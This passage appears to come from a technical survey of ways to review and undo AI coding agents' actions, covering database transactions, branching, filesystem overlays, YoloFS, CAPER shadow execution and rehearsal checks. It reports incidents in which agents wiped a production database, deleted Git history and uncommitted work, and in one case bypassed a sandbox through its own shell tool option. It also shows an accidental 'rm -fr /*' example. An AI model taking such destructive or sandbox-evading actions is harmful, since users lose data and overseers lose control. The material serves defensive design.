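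Held transactions can also cause a deadlock that the database cannot detect. In an ordinary deadlock, two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, and the database cancels one of them. But suppose the held statement is a `TRUNCATE`, which locks out even readers, and the approver opens a second connection to count the table's rows. The count cannot run until the transaction ends, and the transaction stays open until the approver decides. The approver's wait happens outside the database, so the database finds no cycle, and the deadlock lasts until a timeout or a person ends it. The approver's queries should therefore go through the connection that holds the transaction.

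### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback covers less than the word suggests, and the gaps differ between databases. The worst one in MySQL is the implicit commit. Most statements that change a table's structure commit the open transaction before they start:

```sql
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM test_accounts);
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN test_flag;  -- commits the DELETE first
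ROLLBACK;                                     -- nothing left to undo
```

An approver who looked at the counts after the third statement would be reviewing damage that could no longer be rolled back. `TRUNCATE` can't be rolled back in MySQL either. PostgreSQL can roll back most structural changes, including `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE`, and the few commands it can't, such as `DROP DATABASE`, fail with an error inside a transaction. For MySQL, the harness has to recognise these statements and send them to a copy of the database. This relies on text matching, but the list of statements is short and published in the manual.

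Stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database, can contain a `COMMIT`. In MySQL, calling such a procedure during the review commits the harness's transaction. PostgreSQL stops with an error if a procedure runs `COMMIT` inside a transaction the caller opened. MySQL also has older storage engines, such as MyISAM, that do not support transactions.

Sequences, the counters that generate IDs, keep their new values after a rollback. Usually this only leaves a gap in the numbering, which matters if, say, invoices have to be numbered without gaps. But if an agent resets a PostgreSQL sequence to 1 with `setval`, rolling back does not restore the old value. Inserts then fail because the new rows get IDs that are already taken.

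A trigger or function can also have external effects, because PostgreSQL extensions can send web requests or connect to a different database. *Cordon* (2026), a design for transactions that cover an agent's tool calls, queues external effects and releases them only after the checks have passed. The harness can queue messages it sends itself, but not a web request that a trigger sends from inside the database. Other effects begin only at the commit, so measurements taken during the review would not include them. For example, PostgreSQL holds `NOTIFY` messages until the commit, and a program listening for them might then email 50,000 customers.

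The most common gap with agents is probably that they can run a Python script or a migration tool from the shell. The script or tool opens its own database connection, which the harness's transaction does not cover.

### Ways to review for longer

If a person has to approve a statement, the harness can run it, record its effect and roll back at once, so the transaction holds no locks while the reviewer reads the record. After approval, the harness runs the statement again. The data may have changed in the meantime, so the harness has to check whether the approval still applies.

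*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking whether an action is still safe after the data has changed. The tests ran 16 kinds of scripted infrastructure operation on PostgreSQL, and another writer changed the data just before each operation took effect. The strictest check refused the action if anything in the database had changed, the second if the relevant row's version number had changed, and the third if the conditions that made the action safe no longer held. In 1,600 cases where the intervening change was harmless, the first check blocked every action, the second blocked 80% and the third blocked none. None of the checks let through an unsafe write under the conditions the test had declared, whereas 45.5% of writes made without a check were unsafe.

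Checking conditions appears to work best, provided somebody lists the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, and all five got past the check. For the shop, the conditions might be that the statement still deletes the same 40 customers and that none of them has ordered anything since the review. If the harness can't express such conditions, it should fall back on the stricter checks, even though they produce more false blocks.

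They also found that the harness should not rely on the model's output to identify which version of the data the model was shown. When the version number came from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the software recorded the version itself. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. Bindschaedler and colleagues apply the same idea to the approval, storing a fingerprint of exactly what the reviewer saw and checking it again just before the action. Their evidence comes from replaying 271,035 records of past reviews and edits, so it shows that the bookkeeping is feasible but not that it prevents harm in use.

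Prepared transactions allow delayed approval, but they exist to coordinate commits across several databases within moments and are a poor fit for a slow reviewer. PostgreSQL's `PREPARE TRANSACTION` detaches a transaction from its session and saves it to disk, and anyone with the right permission can later commit it by name, even after a restart. Until then, the transaction still keeps its locks and holds up cleanup. The idle timeout cannot end it because it has no session, so a forgotten one can block writers for weeks.

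Soft deletion, by contrast, commits immediately but only marks rows as deleted. The agent fills in a `deleted_at` column for the customers, and the application hides any row that has a date there. One more `UPDATE` can then undo a mistaken deletion. For this to work, every query in the application must check the column, and the agent's database account must lack permission to run a real `DELETE`. Soft deletion also does not protect values that an `UPDATE` overwrites.

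After a bad commit, an administrator can use point-in-time recovery to restore a full backup and replay the database's log of changes up to just before that commit. PostgreSQL lets the harness name that moment in advance with `pg_create_restore_point`. Restoring the whole database also discards other users' later changes, so administrators often restore to a separate server and copy the lost rows back. This can take hours, and it works only if someone was already saving the backups and logs.

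### Branches and clones

A branch gives the agent a separate database to change. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. Branches usually share data through copy-on-write, where the system copies a piece of data only when it changes. A new branch of a huge database therefore takes up almost no space at first.

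Products implement branching at different levels. Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, marks a point in the log of changes and rebuilds the branch's data from there on demand. Dolt stores data as a tree of pieces identified by their hashes, much as Git does, so a new branch is little more than a pointer. Xata and Tiger share disk blocks between branches in the storage beneath PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database itself on filesystems such as XFS or Btrfs, but nobody can be connected to the original while it is being cloned, so cloning a busy production database means an outage.

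*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) lists three awkward alternatives to branching: restoring a snapshot of the entire database, copying the affected rows to a scratch table, and keeping an undo log in the application.

Database branching is fast enough for reviewing one deletion, which takes a single branch for an afternoon. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many branches took seconds or minutes to set up, which is too slow for a check on every statement but trivial next to a two-hour review. Ang and colleagues tested a much heavier load, imitating agents that explore up to a thousand alternatives. They ran five kinds of agent work on six systems, and no system completed all five within two hours. Neon allowed only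 20 live branches at once. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

Applying the approved change to the main database is harder. Of the production systems in the benchmark, only Dolt fully supported comparing and merging branches. On Neon, the harness has to compute the diff itself and then run the statement again on the main database, with the same checks for intervening changes as before. Neon also cannot branch a single table, according to *Git4Data* (2026), so the reviewer's copy contains the whole database, including personal data.

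A database branch confines many of the effects that a rollback doesn't undo, including structural changes, implicit commits and reset counters. It also confines changes made by a migration tool that opens its own connection, provided the tool connects to the branch's address rather than production's.

### The July 2026 migration incident

*Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reports that a Claude Opus 5 agent confused those two kinds of address on 28 July 2026. A developer had connected the agent to a personal website's production database, hosted on Supabase, and let it repair the database's structure by itself. In a Reddit post quoted in the entry, the developer wrote that Claude Code "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes.

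The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the difference. Its name and purpose suggest a preview. Prisma replays a project's migrations (scripted changes to a database) in a temporary "shadow database" to find out what structure they produce, and the agent had given it the production database's address for this. Madden, writing for Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt.

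Antipov (2026) lists the losses in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the Reddit post. The reset hit all 22 tables, which held almost 130 entries about software tools as well as users, reviews and likes. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated migrations folder that did not include `BlogPost` or `ApiKey`, so those two tables vanished completely. The agent noticed, stopped and told the developer it was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

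Two users of the hosting company Railway have described the same mistake first-hand, without mentioning an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi's database went from 66 applied migrations to no tables, with no backup. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim's database still had all 37 tables, with the correct structure, but had lost its data. Row counts would have revealed that loss, but a diff of the structure would not.

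An open transaction would not have helped in any of these cases, because Prisma opened its own connection. Even a perfect record of the effects could have misled an approver. It would have listed 22 dropped tables, which is the correct result for a shadow database because it is disposable. An approver should not allow the same change on production, so the diff has to include the database's name.

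That name should come from the server, over the same connection that makes the change. The agent may not know it, and the command may not contain it. In a similar case, Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* found that an agent had picked up the production address from a settings file in its working folder. On PostgreSQL, the harness can ask:

```sql
SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), inet_server_port(),
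       (SELECT name FROM deployment_marker);
```

`deployment_marker` is a one-row table that the administrator creates in each database to hold a name such as "production" or "test". The harness reads the name and refuses to proceed if it differs from the target the user approved. A clone of production also contains the name "production", so whoever makes the clone has to change it before the agent connects. A migration tool opens its own connection, so the harness has to check every address it passes to the tool, including the shadow database's.

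Prisma 8 has a marker too, but Madden describes it as a record of the version of the database's structure. A migration will not run if the database is not at the expected version. This check catches many wrong addresses, but it would not distinguish production from a test copy at the same version. Prisma 8 also plans migrations without a shadow database, which removes that particular risk. Madden says the company will soon offer a service that tries migrations on a duplicate of production and can then run them remotely, so the agent never needs the production address.

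## Filesystem staging, snapshots and diffs

An ordinary filesystem has no equivalent of `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`. When a program deletes or overwrites a file, the change takes effect at once for every program on the machine. To review what a shell command does to files, the harness must add its own way to record and undo changes.

Some harnesses have an undo feature, but it may cover only part of what the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves files before its own editing tools change them, so the user can rewind to an earlier prompt. Rewinding does not restore files that a shell command changed, and it skips symbolic and hard links. OpenDev, a terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs the last 50 file operations by its own tools, along with each file's earlier content. That log also misses changes made by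 shell commands, so OpenDev takes a Git snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

### Scans, overlays and journals

To find out what an arbitrary command changed, a harness can scan the disk before and after the command runs, redirect writes to a separate layer (an overlay), or keep a journal of changes as they happen. The table also includes the inverse overlay, a proposed variant.

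| Method | Where changes go | What it stores | Where the diff comes from | How undo works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | The real files, or a copy | Lists of paths, permissions and checksums, plus file contents if undo is needed | A comparison of the two lists | Copy the saved contents back |
| Overlay | A layer above the real files | New versions of changed files, and markers for deletions | The layer, compared with the real files | Discard the layer |
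| Journal (as in YoloFS) | A staging area | A log of changes, and the new contents | A replay of the log | Rebuild an earlier state from the log |
| Inverse overlay | The real files | Old versions of changed files | The old versions, compared with the real files | Copy the old versions back |

A scan compares paths and checksums before and after the command, like the earlier test of `git clean`, but also compares file permissions. This works on almost any system, but reading every file is slow on a large disk. If the user edits files while the command is running, the harness may attribute those edits to the command. A scan of the real directory can detect damage but can't undo it without saved file contents, because a checksum can't restore a file.

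Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can supply the earlier contents of changed files. They take snapshots with little overhead by keeping the old blocks when a file changes. But a snapshot doesn't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's, and Zhong and colleagues warn that rolling back a whole filesystem may discard the user's own unrelated work. The data also has to be on such a filesystem already.

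### Reading a diff from an overlay

Linux has a built-in overlay called OverlayFS. As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, it combines a lower directory (here, the real files) with an upper one that starts empty. Programs see the two merged, but their changes do not affect the real files. When a program first opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper directory, and the changes go into that copy. When a program deletes a lower file, OverlayFS hides it by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper directory.

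The harness can then work out the diff from the upper directory. A whiteout marks a deletion, and a file with no counterpart in the lower directory is new. A file that exists in both has probably been modified, but OverlayFS copies a file as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program changes nothing. The harness has to compare the two versions to be sure.

Counting deletions is harder. If a command deletes `src/` and the 400 files in it, the upper directory contains a single whiteout for `src`. If the command then creates a new, empty `src/`, OverlayFS replaces the whiteout with a directory marked "opaque", which hides everything in the old one. An opaque directory contains no whiteouts, so a program that searched only for whiteouts would report no deletions. To count the lost files, the harness has to list `src/` in the lower directory.

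*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) presents `try`, a tool that runs an unmodified Linux command in an overlay. In one example, a language model writes a clean-up script containing `rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`. The part in the outer quotation marks should produce the script's own directory. When a user starts the script from certain locations, `cd` fails and that part is empty, so the command becomes `rm -fr /*` and deletes everything the user is able to delete. Under `try`, the user instead sees a list that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and chooses whether to apply the changes.

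This gives a dry run to commands that have none, such as `find -delete`. Lamprou and colleagues also compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five commands, including `git clean` and `rsync`. The reported effects matched, except that `try` showed a rename as a deletion and a creation, and reported entries in `rsync`'s log file that `rsync`'s preview had left out. When they applied the staged changes in their benchmarks, the resulting files were identical to those from a run without `try`.

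A staged run can differ from a real one. Commands under `try` run as a kind of local administrator and can write to files they would normally lack permission to change, so a deletion that would fail in a real run may succeed in staging. The tool is meant to protect against accidents and does not try to contain a program that deliberately tries to escape.

The approach is older than AI agents. Mbox, a sandbox built at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, also collects a program's changes in a layer and lets the user commit some of them. AgentFS, made by the database company Turso, applies the approach to agents and keeps the layer in a single database file. According to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs only about 1 MB of extra storage. This figure assumes the agent changes small files, because the first write to any file stores a full copy,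 so changing one line in a 5 GB log would take 5 GB.

### Renames and repeated snapshots

Renaming a file normally changes only its name, so it takes no longer for a large file than for a small one. In OverlayFS, renaming a lower file copies its full contents to the upper directory and leaves a whiteout at the old path. For a directory, OverlayFS by default returns the same error as for a move to another disk, so `mv` copies the whole tree. The `redirect_dir` option avoids the copying for directories but not for files.

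Renames also make the diff harder to read. If an agent sorts 400 photos into folders by year, the reviewer may see 400 deletions and 400 creations, and could easily miss a photo that is really gone. The harness can match deletions to creations by comparing file contents, but this can hide a real loss. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent destroyed 110 legal documents stored in iCloud by copying their empty placeholders and then deleting the originals. A comparison of contents might have paired each empty copy with an empty original and reported 110 harmless renames, leaving the file size of zero bytes as the reviewer's only clue.

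A single upper directory mixes the changes from every command so far, which makes it hard to undo one command at a time. To keep the changes apart, the harness has to freeze the upper directory after each command and put a new one on top. OverlayFS may then have to search every layer to find a file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers had become too long for the mount command, and an agent can run hundreds of commands in a session. Newer kernels can accept the layers one by one, which should avoid that limit but not the need to search the layers.

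*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) introduces BranchFS, a filesystem that lets agents try several approaches in separate branches and commit one to the parent. BranchFS also builds its snapshots from nested layers, and in the same tests it slowed down as the layers accumulated.

### Writing in place and keeping the old version

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to overlays, which is that programs outside the overlay cannot see the staged changes. If an agent edits a web server's settings in an overlay, the server keeps using the old ones. The user has to commit the change to test it, and cannot undo it after that.

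The proposed shell, NaSh, would use an inverse overlay, which writes each change to the real file and saves the old version in a layer belonging to that command. To undo the command, NaSh copies the old versions back. Committing deletes them, which the paper compares to emptying a recycle bin. The real files are always up to date, so a long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow down reading.

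A user could also undo an old command while keeping later ones. If a later command changed the same file, NaSh could detect the conflict from version numbers. A conflict would be harder to detect if one command installed a package and a later command installed another that depends on it, because the two commands may have changed different files. Undoing only the first command would still break the second package.

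An inverse overlay is less suitable for an approver who has to decide before a change can do harm, because the change is live during the review. A backup program might copy the damaged file, or a syncing service might delete it from the cloud. Gyawali and colleagues also suggest automatically discarding the oldest saved versions when the disk gets too full, which a runaway command could trigger. In another of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a fault in Claude Code wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes and filled the disk. The NaSh paper sketches a proposed design and does not test this part of it.

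### How YoloFS stages six system calls

Like an overlay, YoloFS leaves the real files untouched, but it stores file contents separately from their paths. It consists of a Linux kernel filesystem and a command-line program. The harness runs each of the agent's shell commands with YoloFS as the root filesystem, so staging covers the home directory and system files as well as the project.

The contents of new and changed files go into the flat file store, a directory of numbered files. The override tree, held in memory, records where to find each path that has changed. An entry can point to a numbered file, to a location in the real filesystem, or to nothing if the path no longer exists. Whenever the tree changes, the kernel adds a record to the append-only session journal.

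Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a directory `a/` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent makes six system calls, which are requests to the operating system:

| System call | Journal record | Override tree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1 | `a/x` → file 1 |
| 2. Write to the open file | None | No change |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/x` → file 1; `a/y` → nothing |
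| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/x` → nothing; `a/y` → file 1 |
| 5. Create the directory `c/` | Stage `c/` as item 2 | As before, plus `c/` → item 2 |
| 6. Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | `a/` → nothing; `c/` → item 2; `c/b/` → the real `a/`; `c/b/x` → nothing; `c/b/y` → file 1 |

The agent now sees a directory `c/b/` containing `y` and `z`. `z` has no entry of its own, but `c/b/` points to the real `a/`, so YoloFS finds `z` there without having copied it. On the real disk, `a/` still contains all three files with their original contents.

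To show the user a diff, the command-line program replays the journal, rebuilds the tree and compares each path with the real filesystem. The diff shows a new directory `c/`, and `a/` renamed to `c/b/`, with `x` deleted and `y` modified. The agent actually deleted the original `y` and renamed the rewritten `x` to `y`, but the diff shows only the outcome, which is what the user has to decide on. If the user accepts, the original `y` is lost, along with anything from `x` that the agent did not write back in step 2.

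With OverlayFS's default settings, step 6 would have returned an error, and a program such as `mv` would have copied `z`. The diff would then have shown `a/` as deleted and `c/b/y` and `c/b/z` as new files.

If the user commits, YoloFS moves the real `a/` to `c/b/`, deletes `x` and replaces `y` with the staged file. If the user aborts, it clears the tree, the store and the journal.

### Snapshots as markers, and who may commit

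By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. The kernel keeps only one override tree, for the current state, so finding a file takes no longer after 300 snapshots than after one. YoloFS also records which snapshot interval each staged file belongs to. If a program opens the file for writing in a later interval, YoloFS makes a new numbered copy and keeps the old one.

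The records between two markers are enough to produce the diff for one command. Each record includes what the path pointed to before the change. YoloFS writes a "stage" record for both new and modified files, but the old value is "nothing" for a new file and the existing file for a modified one. For each path, the program compares the earliest old value with the final state, so a temporary file that the command created and then deleted does not appear in the diff.

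After each command, the agent receives this diff and can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation Zhong and colleagues call travel. The program rebuilds the tree as it was at that snapshot and records the move in the journal. Rolling back in ZFS discards everything after the chosen snapshot, but YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes. The agent can return to them if undoing was a mistake, and the user can see what the agent undid.

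Only the user can commit or abort the session. The kernel checks the calling process's root filesystem and refuses these requests from any process running inside YoloFS. Agents can get around weaker safeguards. One of the collected reports describes Claude Code bypassing its sandbox by setting an option on its own shell tool.

The user may edit the real files during a long review, so a late commit needs a check for changes made in the meantime, as a delayed database approval does.

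### Why Git is a weak substitute

Most software projects already use Git, so it is an obvious candidate for undo as well. *Cordon* tested this on five scripted failures, without a language model, running 15 trials for each method. Each trial ran a bad step, undid it, and then checked whether the task could resume.

| Undo method | Median differences left | Resume checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
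| `git reset` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset`, then `git clean` | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

`git restore` and `git reset` put back the files that Git tracks but left the untracked files the bad step had created. Adding `git clean` removed those in most of the tasks. The combination still failed in the scenario where the bad step had changed file permissions, because Git records little about permissions beyond whether a file is executable. The median is 0 despite these failures.

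Cordon's developers chose the five failures, so the results do not show how often Git would fail in ordinary use. The 12 passes may also make `git clean` look safer than it is. It deletes untracked files no matter who created them, and in a real project some of those might be the user's new work. Git's undo commands are also a common way to lose data. Several reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe agents wiping out hours or days of uncommitted work with `git reset --hard` or `git restore`.

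Git also misses changes to files outside the repository and to files that the project tells it to ignore. In one report, an agent replaced the entire contents of a `.env` file, where projects keep passwords and keys, with a single setting. Projects usually tell Git to ignore `.env`, in which case `git status` would list no change.

Git's history is in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete. In one report, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in the top directory of a repository instead of its build directory, destroying `.git` and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. OpenDev reduces this risk by keeping its snapshots in a separate "shadow" repository, but it uses `git add .`, which skips ignored files. Undo features can also cause losses. The coding agent Cline renamed `.git` to `.git_disabled` while editing, and an interruption left one user's project without its history.

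### Directories missing from the diff

*Cordon* runs each command in a copy of the workspace and then, without relying on Git, lists the paths that the command created, modified or deleted, or whose permissions it changed. Copying and comparing everything is slow, so *Cordon* leaves some directories out of its snapshots, including `.git`, `node_modules` (downloaded JavaScript packages) and those holding Python's compiled files.

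Most of these are easy to regenerate, but `.git` is not. In the earlier example where `make clean` deletes `src/` and `.git/`, a diff with these exclusions would show that the source files were deleted but not that the history was. An approver might accept the deletion, thinking Git could restore the source.

Cordon would probably not lose the real `.git` this way, because it applies only the changes it has recorded. The danger is greater for a harness that scans the real directory with the same exclusions, or that tests a command in a copy and then runs it again on the real directory. Such a harness would delete the Git history, and its diff would not show the deletion.

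Even a complete diff can make damage to `.git` look trivial. Another agent lost three days of work by running `git stash drop`, which discards a set of changes that the user has put aside. That command changes only one or two small files inside `.git`. If scanning the whole directory is impractical, a harness could instead save Git's list of branches and stashes before and after each command. For other excluded directories, it could at least record whether they still exist and how many files they contain.

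### Secrets the agent has already read

Undo can reverse changes to files, but it can't reverse a program's reading of a password. The program may already have sent the password elsewhere, or printed it, in which case the model's provider has received it too. A diff doesn't show that the password was read, because reading a file doesn't change its contents.

One solution is to hide the file. Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on five projects, each with a script that ran before every Git commit and attempted to copy the system's list of user accounts into the project's README. When they set `try` to hide that list, the script could not copy it. But the user has to know beforehand which files to hide.

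YoloFS can ask the user for permission when a process tries to access a file. Each path has one of five policies: allow, deny, read-only, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest directory above it. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious package, and the package's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path, the operation and the process name. The user can allow or deny the access, once or permanently. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access. Either way, a refusal appears in the record that the user reviews later. The agent cannot answer its own requests or change the policies.

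Users can judge a request to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` much more easily than a request to run `cargo build`, and their answer applies to any command that tries to read the file. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex also needed 0.4. A program allowed every request, so the test measured how often users would be interrupted but not whether they would decide well.

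In these tests, YoloFS did not prompt the user about files inside the project, which is where `.env` usually is, so the user has to add a rule for it. A strict rule may stop the project's own tests from running, because they often need the same file. A path rule cannot distinguish a test that reads a password to log in from a package that reads it to send it elsewhere. If the tests need real passwords, the harness also has to restrict which network addresses the command can reach.

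## Running the whole command in an isolated copy first

Shadow execution can reveal actions that a file diff misses, such as a program reading a password or trying to send it somewhere, because the harness also records the command's system calls in the isolated copy. It works even if the command has no dry-run option and its source code is unavailable.

### One command in CAPER

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues presented CAPER, which rehearses every shell command that a coding agent proposes. The agent works in a Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes. CAPER turns off the container's network access and limits its memory and number of processes. Each command then goes through these steps:

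1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container under `strace`, a Linux tool that logs system calls. The log covers file operations, new processes, connection attempts and printed output. A timeout stops any command that runs too long.
3. It withholds the output from the agent.
4. It compares the workspace before and after the run.
5. It condenses the log and the comparison into a short effects report.
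6. The approver, a separate language model, reads the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. It returns "allow" or "block", with a reason.
7. After "allow", CAPER deletes the snapshot, keeps the container as the command left it, and gives the agent the output. After "block", it deletes the container, starts a new one from the snapshot, and gives the agent the reason.

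An approved command therefore runs exactly once, and its effects are the ones the approver reviewed.

CAPER withholds the output because a rollback cannot make a printed password secret again once the agent has read it. The approver is also a language model, so when CAPER detects a secret in the output, the report gives only its type, such as "private key".

After a block, CAPER also instructs the agent to choose a safer approach rather than retry the same operation in another form. In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have dropped three tables. After the approver blocked the command, the agent read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

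A harness that takes snapshots still needs a good rule for when to restore them. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that restores the snapshot only if the command ends with an error code, but destructive commands often succeed. Horowitz and Heer (2026), in *ShellVis*, give the example of a script meant to sort photos into folders by year. The folders do not exist yet, so `mv` renames each photo to a file named after its year, and each photo replaces the previous one from the same year. No command fails, so Yan's prototype would keep the result. ShellVis runs the script in an overlay every time the programmer saves it and displays the file changes next to the line that caused them, so the programmer can notice the mistake while the real photos are still intact.

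Docker snapshots contain files but not running processes, so a test server the agent had started earlier would be gone after a block. They also leave out folders mounted from the host machine. Developers often mount their project folder to keep using their own editor, but commands in the container then change the real files immediately, and the snapshot can't restore them. The harness has to copy the project into the container instead.

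### What the effects report contains

A typical command produces tens of kilobytes of log, most of it from routine work such as loading libraries. When the container starts, CAPER runs a probe to find which files the shell and tracer open on their own, and later removes those files from the log. It then looks for lasting file changes, connection attempts, printed output and reads of protected files.

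In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project. Its name suggests that it checks dependencies. The log was 165 KB long, and CAPER reduced it to a report of 3.4 KB:

| Part of the report | Contents for `check-deps.py` |
|---|---|
| Execution | Partial failure |
| File changes | None |
| Protected reads | `.env` |
| Output | 165 bytes, with `.env` and the script itself as sources |
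| Connection attempts | Three addresses on port 53, 16 attempts each, all failed because the network was off |
| Coverage | 353 facts about files, three processes |

The approver blocked the command because checking dependencies does not require reading credentials or contacting outside servers. A diff of the files would have shown no changes.

The "sources" are files that the same process had read before it printed the output or tried to connect. This does not prove that any of their contents reached the output or the attempted connection. For example, a process that reads ten files and prints the word "done" has ten sources. CAPER includes the basis for the link in the report so the approver can treat it as a lead rather than proof. The report also lists protected reads, even if the process never prints or sends anything afterwards.

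For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. In another test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool, which also overwrote the source file `src/app.js`. The file shrank from 29 bytes to 11, and the diff showed a line of code replaced by `// removed`. The approver could see the damage without knowing how the tool worked.

Other files get less detail. For `make migrate`, the approver saw only that `app.db` had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and inferred that data was missing. The drop in size was partly luck, because the command had also run `VACUUM`, which returns unused space to the disk. If this was an SQLite database, as seems likely, dropping the tables without `VACUUM` would have left the file at 32 KB. A harness that knows a file is a database should count its tables and rows before and after the command, as it would for a held transaction.

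CAPER's report has a target size of under 4 KB and a hard limit of 8 KB. If the report is too long, CAPER first groups the sources by directory, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the file changes. It always keeps the counts of events observed, included and left out, along with any known uncertainties, so the approver can tell a command that deleted nothing from one whose deletions did not fit in the report.

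The report also records whether the command finished. If a script builds a project for ten minutes and then deletes the source files, a timeout during the build would leave the deletion out of the report. The approver is instructed not to treat the absence of a network or credential effect as proof of safety.

CAPER left fewer tasks harmed than any of the six existing systems in Wu and colleagues' tests, but it handles only shell commands. It leaves file-editing tools to the harness because their calls already contain the change. If an agent uses an editing tool to write harmful code into a script, CAPER can observe the harm when a later command runs the script. But it does not check edits that are harmful by themselves, such as overwriting a settings file.

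### Keeping the result or running the command again

CAPER can easily keep the result of a rehearsal because the container is the agent's only workspace. Other harnesses rehearse in a copy while the real files stay elsewhere. After approval, they can either transfer the recorded changes to the real system or run the command again there. Some systems allow only the second option. For example, a Neon database branch cannot merge its changes back.

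The real run can have different effects from the rehearsal. Suppose a clean-up script deletes logs more than 30 days old. An approver who sees the rehearsal on Friday might approve 200 deletions, but on Monday the script also deletes the logs that passed the 30-day limit over the weekend. A script that deletes a random sample of records will choose different records each time.

The environment may differ too. If `DATABASE_URL` points to a test database in the copy but to the production database on the real machine, a command that emptied the test database in rehearsal will empty the production database when run for real. Other people may also change files between the two runs. If a colleague saves a report in `build/` during the review, the second `make clean` will delete it, even though it was never in the diff. Finally, code may behave differently under observation.

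Keeping the rehearsed result avoids these surprises. The harness deletes the 200 logs that the approver saw and leaves the colleague's report alone. But the result can go out of date. Suppose a command generates a price list from `prices.csv`, and somebody corrects a price during the review. If the harness then copies the rehearsed list into the real folder, the list will contain the old price. Before it keeps a result, the harness has to check that nothing the command read has changed since the rehearsal.

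An approval should also apply to one particular run. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the approver accepts a set of effects in advance, and the software compares the run's actual effects with that set. In its example, an agent updates invoice 4711, and a database trigger makes another change that nobody approved. The SQL command succeeds, but the software compares the operations, tables and numbers of writes, finds the extra change and rejects the run before the commit. It also saves the rejection, so a later process cannot continue as if the update had gone through. If the effects had matched, the run would have received a single-use permit to commit.

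### Four checks from TomasuLLM

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a rehearsed result is still valid, though its purpose is to make agents faster. While the agent waits for one command, a smaller model predicts what the agent will do next, and TomasuLLM runs the predicted commands in isolated copies. If the agent then issues one of those commands, TomasuLLM can return the finished result, provided the result passes four checks.

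An approver can use the same checks after a review. In the version below, only the response to a failed check differs from TomasuLLM's:

A rehearsed command needs four checks before its recorded changes are applied to the real files. The action check tests whether this is the approved command, with the same arguments, folder and environment. The dependency check tests whether every file the rehearsal read has the same contents and every path it failed to find is still missing. The observation check tests whether the saved output matches its recorded checksum, once fields that normally vary have been removed. The effects check tests whether the recorded changes can still be applied to the real files with the expected result.

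If any answer is no:
    rehearse the command again and return to the approver
Otherwise, if the real state has not changed since the copy was made:
    make the copy the real state
Otherwise:
    apply the recorded changes and verify the result
```

When a check fails, TomasuLLM discards the copy and runs the command normally. This suits a system built for speed, because the agent has already decided to run the command. In a safety system, the same fallback would let through effects that nobody had reviewed. The harness should instead rehearse the command again, but it need not ask for approval again if the new effects are identical to the approved ones and the conditions behind the approval still hold.

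In TomasuLLM, the first check fails most often, because the smaller model often guesses the wrong command. After a review, the harness already knows the command, so the second check matters more. In one run, TomasuLLM checked the syntax of `src/logic.js` early, and the agent then edited the file. The file's contents no longer matched the record, so TomasuLLM discarded the result and repeated the check. Creating a file that was missing during the rehearsal can also make the result out of date. For example, a build script might look for `local.conf` and use default settings if it doesn't exist. If somebody creates `local.conf` during the review, the rehearsed build is out of date even though every file the script read is unchanged.

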